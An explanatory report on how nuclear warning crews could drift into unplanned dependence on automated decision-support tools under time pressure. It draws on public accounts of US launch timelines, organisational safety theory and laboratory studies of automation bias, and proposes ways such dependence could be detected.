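# Unplanned dependence on automation in nuclear command: how it could arise under time pressure and how it could be detected

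## How nuclear warning works and what dependence on automation means

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and links that warns a nuclear-armed state of attack, informs its leaders and carries their orders to its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate that the American network has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Software already does part of the network's work. Much of that software is decision support, which sorts, combines or summarises information or makes recommendations, but leaves the formal decision to a person.

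Unplanned dependence would mean that crews and leaders had come to need automation without anyone deciding that they should. A tool may be introduced as an aid and used because it is quick, until some years later people can no longer do the job in the time allowed without it. Secrecy makes direct evidence from nuclear forces scarce, so any assessment of this risk has to draw on theory, experiments, past incidents and other fielded systems. It also has to define dependence carefully, because whether a crew needs a tool depends partly on how many minutes the crew has, and the warning chain determines that time.

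### From detection to order

If Russia launched a missile from a silo towards the United States, infrared sensors on American satellites would detect the heat of the rocket exhaust almost at once. The satellites would send their data to ground stations, which would process it and pass it to US Strategic Command in Omaha (the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations), the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs what happens after detection from public documents and interviews with two former officials, including Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command.

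Warning crews then have to judge whether the attack is real. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes human analysts who interpret the sensor data and weigh the international situation, since a warning of a single launch deserves more doubt in a calm week than in the middle of a war.

Confirmation comes from five ground radar stations, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, which can track missiles in mid-flight. Official doctrine calls for what the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes as "dual phenomenology", meaning agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. The reasoning is that a fault or a trick of the light that produces a false reading in one kind of sensor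 is unlikely to produce one in the other.

Meanwhile, a telephone or video conference has begun. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that more senior people normally join as the evidence gets stronger, but that in a massive surprise attack the officers in charge would probably bring in the president immediately. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in some exercises and real incidents none of the key advisers joined in time, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

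The president alone can order nuclear use and needs nobody's agreement. A military aide carries a satchel with a book of prepared strike options. The book was a thick set of war plans until Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision and planners cut it down to a short menu, so the pressure to summarise predates the software that now does it. The president may also choose to wait or ask for a new option, though planners can improvise only small strikes quickly. If the president orders a strike, a code card confirms the caller's identity and the Pentagon command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The launch crews then check the message's codes against codes in their own safes.

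### The time budget

The time budget is the number of minutes or seconds allotted to each of these steps. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a detailed public version. Blair was a former missile launch officer who argued for ending launch on warning, the practice of firing before the incoming warheads land. His figures are an outside estimate for a Russian land-based missile, counted from the missile's launch.

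| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust plume and alert the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, teams confirm the attack, and computers update the predicted targets |
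| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives an order and proves their identity |
| 18 to 20 | The command centre formats and transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

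US government documents describe the two-sensor rule, the conference and the president's sole authority, but most of the timings lack official support. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate briefing on launch authority, puts the outer limits at around 30 minutes for a long-range missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one from a submarine close to American shores. Outside analysts estimated how those minutes divide among the steps, and their figures are less independent of one another than their frequent repetition suggests. Knight-Boyle's interviews are valuable evidence about procedure, but she cites Blair for several of her timings, so those do not independently confirm his.

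Estimates of the president's share of the time vary. Blair's table allows up to seven minutes for deliberation. In his 2018 article, he wrote that the briefing might shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations, with six minutes or less to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports that "some analysts" put the figure below ten minutes, including time to absorb the information. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three minutes at best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, published a calculation in which launch procedures take about two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarine missiles, leaving at most 28 or 18 minutes respectively for warning and decision together. The estimates differ partly because subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and empty every silo leaves far less time than subtracting only the launch procedure.

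Blair's table doesn't include a submarine launch, but its land-based timings can be used for a rough estimate. Warheads from a submarine could land at about minute 15, before the president in Blair's timeline has finished deliberating. If the first report still takes four minutes, and the first American launch still comes five minutes after the president's order, six minutes remain for notification, briefing, radar confirmation and decision combined, compared with thirteen in the land-based case. If the whole five-minute salvo has to leave its silos before the first warhead arrives, only one minute remains. Crews might report faster than this estimate assumes, and radar could detect a nearby missile sooner, but some steps would still have to be drastically shortened or skipped.

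The order of events in the table is also hard to reconcile with the two-sensor rule, because the president joins the conference before radar has confirmed anything. Knight-Boyle accepts that a president might order a launch at that point. The rule may apply to the final attack assessment and not the first call, as Chambers and colleagues seem to describe it. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a stricter rule, in which the system triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. The public record does not settle when the rule applies.

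Chambers and colleagues describe leaders who move back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, rather than following a fixed sequence towards launch. They consider a disarming attack on the whole American force the least likely of the extreme cases. Submarines at sea would survive it, so a president could wait. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, likewise notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may have days or weeks in some crises. Blair had argued in 2018 that military commanders have historically rejected the idea of riding out an attack, and that exercises still pressed the president for a fast answer. Even if Chambers and colleagues are right about the odds, Blair's point matters for dependence on automation because designers and trainers fit tools and drills to the tightest deadline they take seriously, and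 crews carry those habits into slower crises.

Other countries face different time pressures. According to Blair (2014), the Soviet Union refused to delegate launch authority to its commanders in advance, as American presidents had done conditionally. It dug deep command bunkers, adopted launch on warning after the American example, and built a "dead hand" apparatus to automate retaliation. This history does not establish how Russia's system works today. India and Pakistan share a border, so missiles between them travel a much shorter distance and leave less time for warning. Saltini and colleagues describe both countries' command systems as centralised, with less infrastructure and with command hubs close to the political capital, which raises the fear that a single strike could disable them. There seem to be no public timetables as detailed as Blair's for either country.

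### What automation can do at each step

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide these functions into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A system may be highly automated in one class and barely automated in another.

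Data collection is the most automated part of the warning chain. Satellites and radars monitor Russia for signs of a missile launch, such as exhaust plumes, and reporting systems track the readiness of American forces without anyone having to telephone each base.

For the next stage, analysis, Saltini and colleagues describe algorithms that merge the raw sensor feeds, compute each missile's trajectory, point of impact and time to target, and classify alerts against preset thresholds. Analysts verify the results, but because time is so short, pre-configured software does much of the calculation and flags what looks most urgent. For recommendation, command centres have software that lays out options and their consequences for leaders who must decide quickly. Action is less automated in the American system, where software composes the launch message once a human has decided. The Soviet "dead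 hand" automated much more of this last stage. Much of the detail remains classified, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred parts of their account from open sources.

Official promises to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out, apply mostly to the last two functions. Dependence can grow in the first two without any change in who approves what. A president who decides alone, using a picture that software assembled and nobody had time to check, still has the authority to decide but has lost part of the means to exercise it. Shanahan worries in particular about software in neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, where nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped what they see.

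The boundary between analysing and recommending is also less firm than the scheme suggests. A summary that reports "high confidence" and omits a conflicting sensor reading is not formally a recommendation, but in a 30-second briefing it may still determine the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, and can place new coordination demands on the operator. For example, an analyst who used to work out a missile's track by hand would now have to judge whether a computed track is plausible, which requires a different skill.

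### Reliance, dependence and silent drift

Reliance means acting on a tool's output without checking it independently. Dependence means that a crew can no longer do its duty to the required standard, in the time allowed, without the tool. One can observe reliance by watching people work, but someone has to take the tool away to observe dependence.

In Blair's timetable, a warning team has about three minutes between detection and first report. Suppose two teams consult the same summary tool at every alert, but without it one could still produce an accurate report in two and a half minutes, while the other would need five. The teams would look identical in daily work, but only the slower one would be dependent on the tool. If the time allowed fell to two minutes, as it might in a submarine launch, both would be dependent. Dependence therefore varies with the crew, the task, the tool and the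 deadline. A crew can become dependent because its skill fades, its work grows more complex or its deadline is shortened.

"Can no longer" also implies a baseline. Chambers and colleagues found that the American habit of closely watching adversary nuclear forces had withered since the Cold War, and that most people likely to advise a president in a nuclear crisis had barely encountered the procedure. If such advisers floundered without a software aid, the software need not be the cause; they may never have had the skill. (A crew of recent recruits is a different matter. None of its members has lost anything, but the organisation may have lost a capacity that earlier crews possessed.)

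Several related terms describe errors of judgement, which are a separate problem from dependence. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool raised no alert, as when a warning officer overlooks a real launch on a raw sensor display because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an officer reports an attack because the software has mistaken a satellite test flight for one. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a tool that has usually been right, and it makes both errors more likely. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects automated advice that is better than their own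 judgement.

None of these is the same as dependence, though they can contribute to it. A crew that follows a false alert despite having the time and skill to check it shows bias but not dependence. Another crew may know its tool's exact error rate, weigh each output correctly, and still be unable to do the job when the tool fails. Even a crew that distrusts its software can depend on it if the deadline rules out any other way of working.

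Dependence also differs from ordinary use, justified trust and formal delegation, which are often harmless. With ordinary use, people may still be able to manage without the tool, as when someone who uses a calculator every day can still do the sum on paper fast enough. Justified trust is reliance in proportion to a tool's demonstrated accuracy, and too little trust can lead to deaths, just as too much can. But justified trust doesn't guarantee a fallback, because the alternative may deteriorate during years in which the tool proves accurate. Formal delegation is an open decision by a responsible authority to hand a function to a machine. The "dead hand" was an example of delegation because somebody chose to build it.

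Silent drift is a gradual move from optional use of automation to dependence on it, a change that no responsible authority decided on or recorded. Both parts of the definition are necessary, as three cases show.

Crews on the ground in Colorado depend entirely on infrared warning satellites to see a missile rising from a Siberian silo. "Lost capacity" describes this poorly, because humans never had the capacity. The dependence may be dangerous in some circumstances, but it is acknowledged. Governments bought the satellites openly, planned around them and added radar as an independent check.

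A warning crew does not depend on a tool that summarizes sensor reports if the crew could stop using it tomorrow and still report accurately and on time. This is true even if the crew uses the tool every shift and trusts it too much. Too much trust would be a reason to correct the crew's judgement.

Suppose instead that commanders introduced the same tool as optional, crews stopped practising the older method, and they would now miss the deadline in a test without the tool. Only this case is silent drift, because the crews came to need the tool without any order making it necessary, and the manual still lists it as an aid.

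Drift can occur even when a tool has been approved. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that a decision-support tool for the president and senior advisers was in development, after a Pentagon requirements council had approved its high-level requirements in early 2018. Such a record shows a decision to acquire a tool, but unless it also specifies what users must still be able to do without the tool, it doesn't show whether anyone decided that they should need it. If a responsible authority later discovers the dependence, weighs it and accepts it in writing, the drift has ended, although the crew is still as dependent as before.

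## Theory: how dependence can grow without a decision

Warning crews could come to need a tool without any authority deciding that they should, most likely through a series of smaller choices about deadlines, data, training and staffing. Five researchers described parts of this process before the current interest in AI for nuclear warning. They drew on examples from industrial plants, shipping, the space shuttle, a friendly-fire accident and the introduction of new technology into several professions. None of them says how fast this drift should happen, and applying their ideas to nuclear forces takes some inference.

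### Five accounts of drift

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered plants run by a computer, with a human operator who takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the computer and replace it in an emergency. Operators used to maintain the skills for both jobs by running the plant. Without that daily work, their manual skill deteriorates and their knowledge becomes harder to recall, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced when an emergency occurs. The emergency also demands more skill than normal running, because a takeover usually means that something has already failed.

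Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators, because the first people to monitor an automated plant are often its former manual operators, who draw on skills their successors will never acquire. A tool could therefore seem safe for a decade while the only people able to work without it were a few approaching retirement. She also observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A warning officer who had been supervising a summary screen and suddenly had to work from raw data would have no comparable time to understand the situation.

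When a computer applies rules faster than a person can, and to more variables, the operator can't verify in real time that it is applying them correctly, because checking the computer's work is no easier than doing it. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Some of Bainbridge's own evidence counts against a drift into dependence. She quotes an earlier finding that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light, but often overrode it when loads were heavy. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

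Bainbridge explains how people could lose the ability to take over, but not why an organisation would use up the time that automation saves. Woods (2002) offers an explanation in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, which he calls the law of stretched systems. He claims that every system operates at its capacity, and that people will use any improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". He illustrates this mainly with Cordesman and Wagner's history of the 1991 Gulf War. Engineers had designed much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify the work, but commanders pushed each advance to its limit and asked crews to do more, faster and in more complicated ways.

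The claim that this happens to every system is surely too strong. Woods uses "law" for a regularity he draws from observational studies, and he gives no measurements of its size. He says reviewers miss the process because people adapt to the extra complexity well enough to hide it, and that reviewers blame human error when the adaptation fails.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why many separate adaptations tend to move in the same direction. He pictures work as moving within boundaries set by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers press for efficiency and staff try to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. Any single change may look like a harmless experiment.

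Multiple layers of protection make this movement harder to notice, because a lapse in one layer has no immediate effect while the others hold. Rasmussen traces the 1987 capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge to decisions that separate people made about the ship's design, its cargo, passenger numbers, berths and schedules. Each was trying to economise locally, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used. A warning crew could lose its ability to work by hand in a similar way. A training office might cut manual drills, assuming that crews have time for a slow check, while a commander shortens the deadline, assuming that crews are well drilled.

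Rasmussen wrote mainly about companies under commercial pressure, which nuclear forces don't face in the same form. Staff shortages and the flight time of missiles might create similar pressure, but this is conjecture. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation study, reproduces the drift he described. This suggests his account is coherent, though a model built on his concepts can't show that any real organisation behaves as he supposed.

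Pressure alone doesn't explain why people carry on after seeing warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why they do in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers at NASA and one of its contractors repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the next finding easier to accept, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers mostly followed the rules, but the official standard of acceptable damage loosened. Similarly, a warning crew doing its yearly drill without the tool might miss its target time by five seconds one year and ten the next, with a sensible explanation recorded each time.

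Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher, described a different process in his book *Friendly Fire*. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, although a radar aircraft was controlling both flights. Snook explains the accident partly by practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Local habits can work well until separate units have to coordinate closely and each expects the others to follow the written rules. The 2007 transfer from Minot Air Force Base, in which a bomber crew unknowingly carried nuclear warheads across the United States, also involved skipped checks. An inspector who compared this year's manual with last year's might find the kind of change Vaughan described, in which engineers changed the written standard, but would miss practical drift because the written rules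 stay the same.

### From optional aid to necessary tool

Together, these accounts suggest a sequence by which a warning crew could come to need a tool. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has publicly documented the whole sequence in a nuclear force.

| Step | A choice that seems reasonable at the time | What the person choosing may not see |
|---|---|---|
| An optional aid saves time | A commander lets crews use a summary tool that did well in trials | What the organisation will later do with the saved time |
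| More data and faster reporting absorb the saving | Engineers connect more sensors, and commanders ask for reports sooner | Whether crews could handle the new load by hand |
| Crews stop opening raw data | An officer skips sources that have almost always agreed with the summary | That colleagues skip the same sources |
| Unaided practice and posts shrink | Trainers replace manual drills with more urgent subjects, and personnel managers move analysts to units that are short of staff | That the deadline has become tighter since the last review |
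| Procedures come to assume the tool | Writers update the checklist to match what crews already do | That nobody has recently tried the work without the tool |

Woods accounts for the second step and Bainbridge for much of what follows from the fourth. At the third step, Rasmussen's pressure to save effort combines with the more immediate pressure of time. Hill and Gerras (2024), of the US Army War College, argue that people will improvise when a machine produces decisions faster than they can consider them. Officers may approve recommendations in bundles or defer to the machine too readily. They may also change its settings without permission, for example by switching from a detailed view to a summary, lowering the priority of some alerts or letting the software handle more cases alone. These fixes solve an urgent problem, so they tend to become routine.

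Hill and Gerras are writing about intense conventional war, with a constant stream of targets. Genuine missile warnings are rare, so a nuclear warning crew is less likely to face a backlog of thousands of decisions. It could still face a single event with too many data feeds to read, and it could get into the habit of skipping feeds during routine work, such as identifying test flights and space launches.

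No single approval covers the whole sequence, because the choices belong to different offices, may be years apart, and are each made as if the rest of the system were fixed. The commander who authorises the tool isn't deciding how many analysts the unit will employ five years later. The personnel manager who moves those analysts can cite accurate workload figures that show the unit coping well, but the crew produced those figures with the tool switched on.

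Someone can write a tool into a checklist, and someone else can sign the new version, even if nobody has considered whether crews could manage without the tool. People can approve the acquisition of a tool in the same way. A signed checklist might therefore look like a decision to depend on the tool even if nobody made one.

By the time the checklist changes, it would be hard to restore the crews' ability to work unaided. A commander who switched off the tool would face late reports, and retraining would require experienced people whom the unit may no longer have, so even a commander who saw the problem clearly would have a reason to leave it for next year. An earlier step is much easier to reverse, but there are fewer signs of dependence at that stage.

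Reliance on automation can also be planned openly. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude more safely than they can. The flight manual tells them to stay out of the loop and monitor the launch closely.

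### An invented example in seconds

Suppose a crew has a starting deadline of 180 seconds and checks four sources one after another, at 35 seconds each. The checks take 140 seconds, which leaves 40 to spare. These numbers are invented, but the starting deadline is close to the roughly three minutes that Blair's timetable allows between detection and the first report.

The crew then receives a tool that summarises the sources. Because it saves time, engineers expand the system to 12 sources. A full manual check would now take 420 seconds. With the tool, the crew spends 40 seconds reading the summary and 70 seconds opening two sources, for a total of 110 seconds. Since the crew finishes with more than a minute to spare, commanders cut the deadline to 120 seconds.

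| Stage | Deadline | Original 4 sources by hand | All 12 sources by hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 180 | 140 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| After expansion | 180 | 140 | 420 | 110 |
| After the deadline cut | 120 | 140 | 420 | 110 |

After the expansion, the wording of the crew's duty determines whether it depends on the tool. If the crew must take account of all 12 sources, it depends on the tool, because checking them by hand takes 420 seconds and the deadline is 180. If it must still report only from the original four, it can do that by hand. Once the deadline is cut, the crew needs the tool in either case, because checking even four sources by hand takes 20 seconds too long. It has become dependent even though nobody has lost skill or trusted the tool too much.

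Fading skill would make matters worse by leaving the crew less able to check the tool as well as less able to replace it. Suppose that after a few years without practice each manual check takes 45 seconds instead of 35. Checking the original four sources would then take 180 seconds. Even with the tool, reading the summary and opening two sources would take 130 seconds, so the crew could open only one before its deadline.

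The remaining checks are also weaker than they look. If the summary is wrong and exactly one of the 12 sources would reveal the error, a crew that opens two sources at random has a one-in-six chance of finding it. If two sources would reveal the error, the chance of opening at least one is about 32 per cent. Experienced officers would probably choose better than chance. But if the tool suggests which sources to open, their choice is no longer independent of the tool they are checking.

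Two analysts who split the original four sources evenly would finish in 70 seconds, well within the new deadline, ignoring the time they need to compare notes. The fallback would then still work after the deadline cut, but not after the later loss of a post. The personnel manager might see the second analyst as spare capacity, because the aided crew never needs both.

Commanders could have good reasons for shortening the warning crew's deadline. They might want to give the president another 60 seconds to think, which many people would regard as one of the best uses of automation in nuclear command. But the crew would then have 60 fewer seconds for checking by hand, so a reform that gives the president more time to judge an attack can also make the president's information depend more on software.

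### Dependence from upstream

A warning crew can also come to depend on a tool that it doesn't use. Suppose a crew has no AI of its own but uses reports from an intelligence centre to judge how tense the international situation is. Analysts at the centre read 200 reports a day and forward the 30 that matter. The centre then installs software that sifts several thousand a day and forwards ten. If the software leaves out a report about a routine missile exercise, the crew may treat an ambiguous launch signal with less doubt than it deserves.

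In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe this kind of change in military decision-making generally. They argue that as software filters and ranks more of the material before people see it, people move from making decisions to supervising them, and responsibility spreads among designers, commanders and operators. Their essay presents no experimental data, but it identifies a difficulty in finding the dependence when responsibility is spread this way. In the invented case, the centre bought its software to manage its own workload, and the warning crew never approved anything. If an examiner removed every tool from the warning crew's room, the crew's performance would not change.

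The examiner would have to switch off the software at the intelligence centre and see what reached the warning crew. The crew might receive thousands of unsorted reports, or almost none, because the centre no longer had enough analysts to sort them. Rasmussen's point about separate decision-makers applies here across organisations. This is more serious because the commander of the warning crew may have no authority to order the test and no list of the tools that other organisations use.

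Upstream software could also weaken the requirement for two independent sensors. If the same program cleaned both infrared and radar data before analysts saw them, one fault could produce the same false picture in both. The crew would see two different sensors agree and have no obvious reason to suspect the shared software. This arrangement is hypothetical, but an audit that counted sensors without tracing how their data was processed would miss it.

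### Whether automation saves time at all

The sequence starts with a tool that saves time, and some critics doubt that AI would save time in nuclear warning. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, accept that software can process sensor data faster than people can. But they argue that the stakes would oblige people to check its output, which could take as much time as the software saves, or more. A crew could not tell from a high accuracy score in testing whether a particular alert is one of the rare mistakes. The software might make errors that no human observer would make, and its reasoning might be too opaque to follow quickly.

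This could happen to the invented crew. With the original four sources, reading the summary and then checking everything by hand would take 40 plus 140 seconds, the entire 180-second window and 40 seconds longer than working without the tool. Bainbridge cites some older evidence for the effect, a study in which computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

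If crews always checked in full, the objection would largely defeat the proposed sequence. Crews would save no time that commanders could use to shorten deadlines, and they would practise the manual method at every alert. But Amoroso and colleagues describe the time that careful people ought to spend on checking. A crew that skips some of the checking does save time, and commanders can then shorten the next deadline accordingly. Their argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that part of the apparent saving may come from work the crew has stopped doing.

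They also distinguish time that is inherently scarce, such as a missile's flight time, from time that is scarce because superiors demand speed. The cut from 180 to 120 seconds in the example is of the second kind. Commanders could reverse it, even though it occurs within a limit that nobody can extend.

Testing whether a tool saves time would require timing the whole task, including the checking, with and without the tool and to the same standard of accuracy. Timing the task only until the summary appeared would favour the tool. Laboratory experiments could test whether people under severe time pressure check less, or override the computer more, as in the finding Bainbridge quotes.

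### Whether a careful organisation can prevent drift

A more hopeful view comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Starting in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They found constant training, overlapping checks and leaders who treated safety as a central goal. People could report mistakes without automatic punishment, and in busy periods authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

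An organisation like that should be good at resisting the sequence above, because its crews would practise without the tool and its junior officers would complain when deadlines became unrealistic. Even staff turnover, which worried Bainbridge, might help, because the steady arrival of new people on a carrier forces everyone to keep teaching and rehearsing. Kahn similarly thinks armed forces could manage the risks of AI better than commercial firms do, because testing, doctrine and rigorous training give them unusual control over the people who use their systems.

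In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that small faults interact in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that one failure triggers the next before anyone can intervene. He concluded that serious accidents in such systems are rare but should be expected, however conscientious the staff.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two views with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The nuclear force looked like a favourable case for high-reliability theory because it had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents. But Sagan found a series of dangerous incidents that he thought fitted Perrow's theory better. He argued that extra safeguards can add complexity and conceal faults, and that organisations learn poorly when people might be blamed for reporting honestly. Secrecy and loyalty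 to the unit can make this worse by keeping bad news from outsiders.

In a 2004 article on redundancy, Sagan also argued that backup systems can share a hidden fault, and that people may relax because they expect someone else to catch an error. He added that organisations may respond to a new safeguard by running greater risks, for instance by working faster. His argument applies directly to automated aids. The tendency to take greater risks is close to Woods's law, and it means that confidence from a good safety record could become a reason to shorten a deadline.

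La Porte and Rochlin objected to being cast as the optimists in this debate. They said they had studied how some organisations perform so well, and had not claimed that any organisation could rule out accidents. The historical record allows both readings, because a false alarm that officers catch in time can be evidence of a dangerous system or of a competent one. The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't show which reading is right.

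Sagan seems to have the stronger case on one point, that a disciplined nuclear organisation can have serious weaknesses without its leaders knowing. This makes it plausible that dependence could grow unnoticed, but he was studying accidents and near-accidents, and a force could have many of those without losing its ability to work without automation. Intensive training does not rule out dependence either, because a force that rehearses constantly with its tools switched on could be highly reliable in the situations it rehearses and still lose the ability to use the older method. Kahn's argument has the same limit, since control over users prevents dependence only if commanders use it for that purpose.

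The two views predict different results from a test that nobody has published for nuclear warning crews. Examiners would test ordinary crews without notice, measuring their speed and accuracy without the tool, and repeat the test over several years as the tool's use increased. If high-reliability theory is the better guide, unaided performance should hold steady, crews should report their own weaknesses before the examiners find them, and commanders should refuse to shorten a deadline that unaided crews can't meet. If crews are drifting into dependence, unaided performance should decline, or fall further behind a growing workload, while routine readiness reports stay favourable. The examiners would need to measure skill, workload and deadlines separately, because a crew can become dependent without losing its skills, as the invented crew did.

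## Laboratory experiments on time pressure, complexity and automated advice

The drift described in the previous section begins when a crew saves time by not checking some of a tool's output. For more than thirty years, psychologists have studied whether people do this, mostly with simple tasks on a screen, such as watching gauges, searching images or solving puzzles. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the automated aid will be wrong, and so knows when a person should have overruled it. Most of the studies measure reliance by how often people follow the aid's advice, which doesn't show whether they checked it first.

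### Steady automation and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in other systems, and they had to deal with any it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths among people with the variable routine.

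When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were also steering and managing fuel. A warning officer watching one screen may check the software better than a colleague who is also on a conference call.

People also paid less attention when a routine's record was steadily poor, so this experiment alone doesn't show that people watch the best tools least. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested an automated system that failed only once, which is closer to a nearly perfect tool. People were more likely to miss the failure if they had other tasks to do, and if it came late in the session rather than early.

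People have little reason to watch a nearly perfect tool. Someone who checks every output of a tool that is wrong once in 20 times will find errors fairly often. If the tool is wrong once in 10,000 times, the same person could check for months and find nothing, while neglecting other work that plainly needs doing. They would also get hardly any practice at recognising a failure. If they stopped checking, nothing would look different until the tool went wrong.

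A more accurate tool can still be safer overall even if its users miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose one tool makes ten errors per 100 outputs and its users miss 20% of them, while another makes one error per 100 outputs and its users miss 80%. On average, the first tool lets through two errors per 100 outputs and the second lets through 0.8. But users of the second tool are much less likely to catch any given error, which matters more where a single uncaught error could be catastrophic.

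The kind of error a tool makes also affects how people use it. Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues, in *Understanding reliance on automation*, gave 120 adults a simulated combine harvester with an imperfect obstacle detector. Frequent false alarms led people to rely on the detector too little when it sounded. Officers might similarly be slow to believe a real alarm from a warning tool with a history of false ones.

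### Missed events and wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured omission and commission errors separately in an experiment they published in 1999. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for dangerous readings. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was fallible but that the gauges and map were always right. There were 100 events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

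Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. They skipped an easy check, since looking at a gauge or map elsewhere on the screen would have exposed the error.

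These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who thought it was wrong more often tended to follow fewer wrong instructions, but low confidence in the aid was not enough to make most of them check. A survey that asked warning crews how much they trusted their software could therefore miss a good deal of over-reliance.

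The aid also improved overall results. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided group. A commander who saw only those totals would rightly conclude that the aid helped, but would not know that its users missed 13 times as many unannounced events. The students with the aid steered no better and found the session just as difficult, so it did not noticeably free up attention for other work.

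In a second experiment Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average participants missed about three in ten of the unannounced events. If two people had each missed that many independently, both would have missed the same event only about one time in ten, so the pairs evidently did not act as two independent checks. This fits Sagan's warning that people may relax when they expect someone else to catch an error, although the experiment can't show that this was the reason.

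Telling students that they *must* verify every instruction also made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Learning to question an instruction may be easier than learning to keep looking for events that occur without an alert.

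In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that the bias affects experts and teams as well as novices and individuals. The claim about training is fair if it means that no training eliminates the bias, but Skitka's result suggests that the right training can cut one kind of error by about a third.

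These experiments bear on the objection by Amoroso and colleagues that people would have to check an AI's output so carefully that it would save no time. Skitka's students often didn't check, even though they had been told to and could do so at a glance. Officers with years of training and far more at stake would probably check more, but an order to check is weak evidence that they are doing it.

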